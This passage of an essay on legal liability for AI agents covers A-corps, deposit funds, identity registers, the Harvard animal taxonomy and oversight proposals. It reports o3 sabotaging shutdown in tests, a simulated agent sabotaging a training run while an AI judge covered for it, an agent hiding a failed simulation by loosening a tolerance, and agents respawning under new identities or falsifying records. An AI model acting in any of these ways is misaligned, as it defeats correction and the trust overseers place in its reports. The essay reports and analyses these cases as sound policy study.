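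Some evidence suggests that models act to keep themselves running. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. But o3 resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Since wording can matter that much, it is hard to predict how the same model would react to a lawsuit.

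In a 2025 review of the research, Hadfield and Koh report similarly mixed results. Several experiments found that language models choose much as economic theory predicts a rational person would, but other researchers questioned whether the models' preferences are stable. Hadfield and Koh conclude that there is too little evidence to treat AI agents as ordinary economic actors, and warn that findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

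Even a perfectly rational A-corp can't lose more than it owns, so a small one would have the same weak incentive to be careful as the firm with only $20,000. Let g be what it gains from a shortcut, p the chance that the shortcut causes harm, r the chance that a court makes it pay, H the harm and K everything the A-corp owns. If it cares only about its money, it will avoid the shortcut when

p × r × min(H, K) > g

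where min(H, K) is the smaller of the harm and the A-corp's assets. Suppose reserving toner with three wholesalers saves the supplies A-corp $60 and always costs the other two $180 between them. If half of such cases lead to payment, the A-corp expects to pay $90, so it stops. Now suppose another shortcut also saves $60 but has a 2% chance of leaking data and causing $100,000 of harm. Even if a court would certainly make it pay, an A-corp with $2,000 expects to lose only $40, so it goes ahead.

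The fourth premise has a similar weakness. Competition may well eliminate A-corps whose agents work against each other, but not a coherent one that profits from harm nobody traces. Selection can also take many failures to work, so it offers little protection if the first failure is a catastrophe.

An A-corp could still be useful even if AI agents ignored penalties. The wholesaler would have somebody to sue and a fund to collect from, and the human owner would have a reason to protect the $2,000. Much less of the argument therefore has to be true for A-corps to compensate victims than for them to deter harm.

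### Money held against an agent's mistakes

Leibo and colleagues propose a simpler fund, based on the Roman *peculium*. A Roman slave owner could give an enslaved person a separate fund to do business with on the owner's behalf, and the owner was liable only up to the value of that fund. In the modern version, an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could trade.

One proposal treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, without asking whether an AI agent is really a person. An agent could then own a fund and face penalties without having a vote or anyone claiming that it is conscious. Other circumstances might call for other bundles. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, largely to recognise duties owed to the river, whereas a trading agent would mainly need duties of its own.

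The right size for the fund depends on whether it is meant to deter harm or compensate for it. In the data-leak example, an A-corp with more than $3,000 would avoid the shortcut, because a 2% chance of losing that money outweighs the $60 saved. But if a leak happened anyway, a $3,000 fund would cover only about 3% of the harm. Full compensation would take $100,000 or an insurance policy, which a small firm may find hard to afford for a task as small as buying toner.

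A fund is most useful when the principal has disappeared, provided someone independent holds the money. If the agent or its owner could withdraw the money at any time, it might be gone before a claim arrived, so the holder should keep it for a period after the agent stops trading.

### Agents that return under new names

A penalty is also much less effective if the agent can start again under a new identity. Leibo and colleagues note that people cannot easily change their bodies and relationships, while a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which a business sets up to leave its old liabilities behind.

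Suppose the trick with three wholesalers leads to a ban half of the time, and a new registration costs $20. Each use of the trick then saves $60 and costs an average of $10 in new registrations. If the agent also forfeited a $1,000 deposit when banned, the average cost would rise to $510.

Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to make starting again harder. An individualist register would give each agent a lasting identity, tied to its operator if it has one, and would screen for banned agents in disguise. It could also put new agents from a banned operator on probation. A relational register would admit an agent only if others, such as a supervisor that agreed to monitor it, vouched for it. If the supplies agent cheated, its supervisor might face restrictions too, and so would be careful about vouching for a replacement.

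The relational version would be harder to evade, since a banned agent would need new supporters as well as a new key. But it could also shut out honest newcomers. A small firm with no connections might have to pay an established company to vouch for its agent, and large providers could use this power to keep out rivals.

Both versions need reliable records, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify theirs. But permanent records aren't always best. An agent may break a contract by accident, and economic models suggest that keeping records for a long time can concentrate too much business among a few agents with long, favourable histories. A temporary ban combined with a forfeited deposit might be fairer to an agent whose provider has since repaired it.

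A banned agent might also pay a person to stand in for it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that credentials proving someone is human should be non-transferable, but this wouldn't stop a person from using their own credential when an agent tells them to.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Most agents probably don't need a legal status of their own. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a way to identify those that might. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, start from medieval English law on animals and sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

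| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for business owners | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a future network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

The Harvard group compares AI agents to animals, according to their risk and whether they have an owner. Low-risk agents with owners are like Pomeranians, and high-risk ones are like pit bulls. Owners would answer for both, with closer regulation for the high-risk agents. Low-risk agents without owners are like foxes, and the law would mostly tolerate them, though somebody who deliberately released a malicious model could still be liable. High-risk agents without owners are like wolves, which medieval England tried to exterminate. The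 group doesn't necessarily recommend that for AI, but it wants regulation to keep these agents away from anything dangerous.

The supplies agent is a Pomeranian while the firm is in business, but becomes something like a fox if the firm closes and leaves it running, even though the software is the same. The scheme usefully directs attention to whether someone is in charge, but this also means that a classification made at registration can suddenly become out of date.

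The Hugging Face attack fits the pit bull category better than the wolf scenario, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had the means to stop them and could be held to account. Harvard Magazine presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but calling the agents wolves would understate OpenAI's responsibility.

Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, identity, permissions and capabilities. For agents that nobody can trace to a human, he suggests liability like a corporation's, with insurance pools or public compensation funds to pay victims. Like a register, the tags wouldn't identify owners who chose not to take part. A compensation fund could pay victims without the owner's cooperation, although careful businesses might have to pay for harm caused by other people's untraceable agents.

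### Consequences around the system

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI system cannot itself be penalised. A human operator who makes a bad decision may suffer for it later, and knowing this can change the decision beforehand. When an AI agent makes a bad decision, people investigate, retrain the model or restrict its tools, and they and their organisations bear the consequences.

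DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, which would hide that the physics had gone wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their reputation. The agent might predict the damage just as accurately and still loosen the tolerance, because it would not bear the consequences.

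Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty works if it makes an agent's goal harder to achieve, whether or not the agent feels anything. They use words such as "want" only to describe behaviour. This answers an objection based on consciousness, but DeBardeleben's argument doesn't depend on consciousness either. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an agent's goals last long enough for a penalty to interfere with them. If a court takes the money on Monday, that doesn't affect a copy that only had to deliver toner by Friday, but it greatly hinders an AI manager that has to run a business for ten years. DeBardeleben is right about agents with such short-term goals, and says that most deployed systems today have no lasting concern for their own future.

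Developers could try to build in such a concern, but DeBardeleben warns that a system that valued its own continuation might resist being switched off or hide its defects. Arbel and colleagues hope that A-corps would reduce this risk, since agents would have less reason to resist the shutdown of one copy if the A-corp kept its property and commitments. They acknowledge that this solution is incomplete, because a copy might also care about its own survival.

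DeBardeleben also cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. If agents like these ran an A-corp, they might not police each other, and the coherent goals that Arbel and colleagues expect could conflict with its owner's.

DeBardeleben instead proposes keeping organisations responsible and having them exercise that responsibility before the agent acts, by granting narrow permissions, requiring reversible steps and using a reviewer that differs from the agent. This suits a laboratory that controls its own agents but offers less to someone harmed by an agent whose operator has vanished.

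A larger worry about giving AI agents property is that an agent might behave well only until it had enough money and power to do otherwise, or that A-corps might gradually come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can watch and seize assets held openly, that agents with something to lose have less reason to rebel, and that governments can tax A-corps and share the proceeds. These answers assume that governments would still be strong enough to collect taxes and seize assets when it mattered, which people who fear losing control of AI doubt.

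### Legal status as a way to escape blame

Another objection is that AI personhood would let people avoid responsibility. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people could blame an agent that can't apologise, repair the damage or truly suffer a penalty.

The limited liability of an A-corp could have this effect. Like a company that a firm sets up with almost no assets, an A-corp with $2,000 could shield a much richer owner from most of a large claim, unless a court decided that $2,000 was too little. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as a way to encourage people to use A-corps, but say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. A law could avoid much of the problem by having victims claim from the agent's fund first, then claim the rest from the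 principal if there was one.

Truthdig proposes "authorized agency" instead. A named human would approve what an agent may do, could stop it at any time, and would remain answerable even when it exceeded its permission. This makes clear whom to ask, but it could make the office manager a moral crumple zone if the firm put her name on the record without giving her real control. Like other systems based on a principal, it also fails if the named person dies, disappears or runs out of money.

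The essay reports that US states are writing legislation to prohibit AI personhood, though it names no state or bill. How far such a law would obstruct an A-corp would depend on its wording. A ban on treating software as a person might not apply to a company that humans own and software runs. Existing company law could also be an obstacle, since Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by a consensus algorithm, which Arbel and colleagues consider a modest step away from their proposal. A compulsory deposit needn't involve personhood, because a state that refused to let an AI agent own anything could still make its principal leave money with a third party before the agent started trading.
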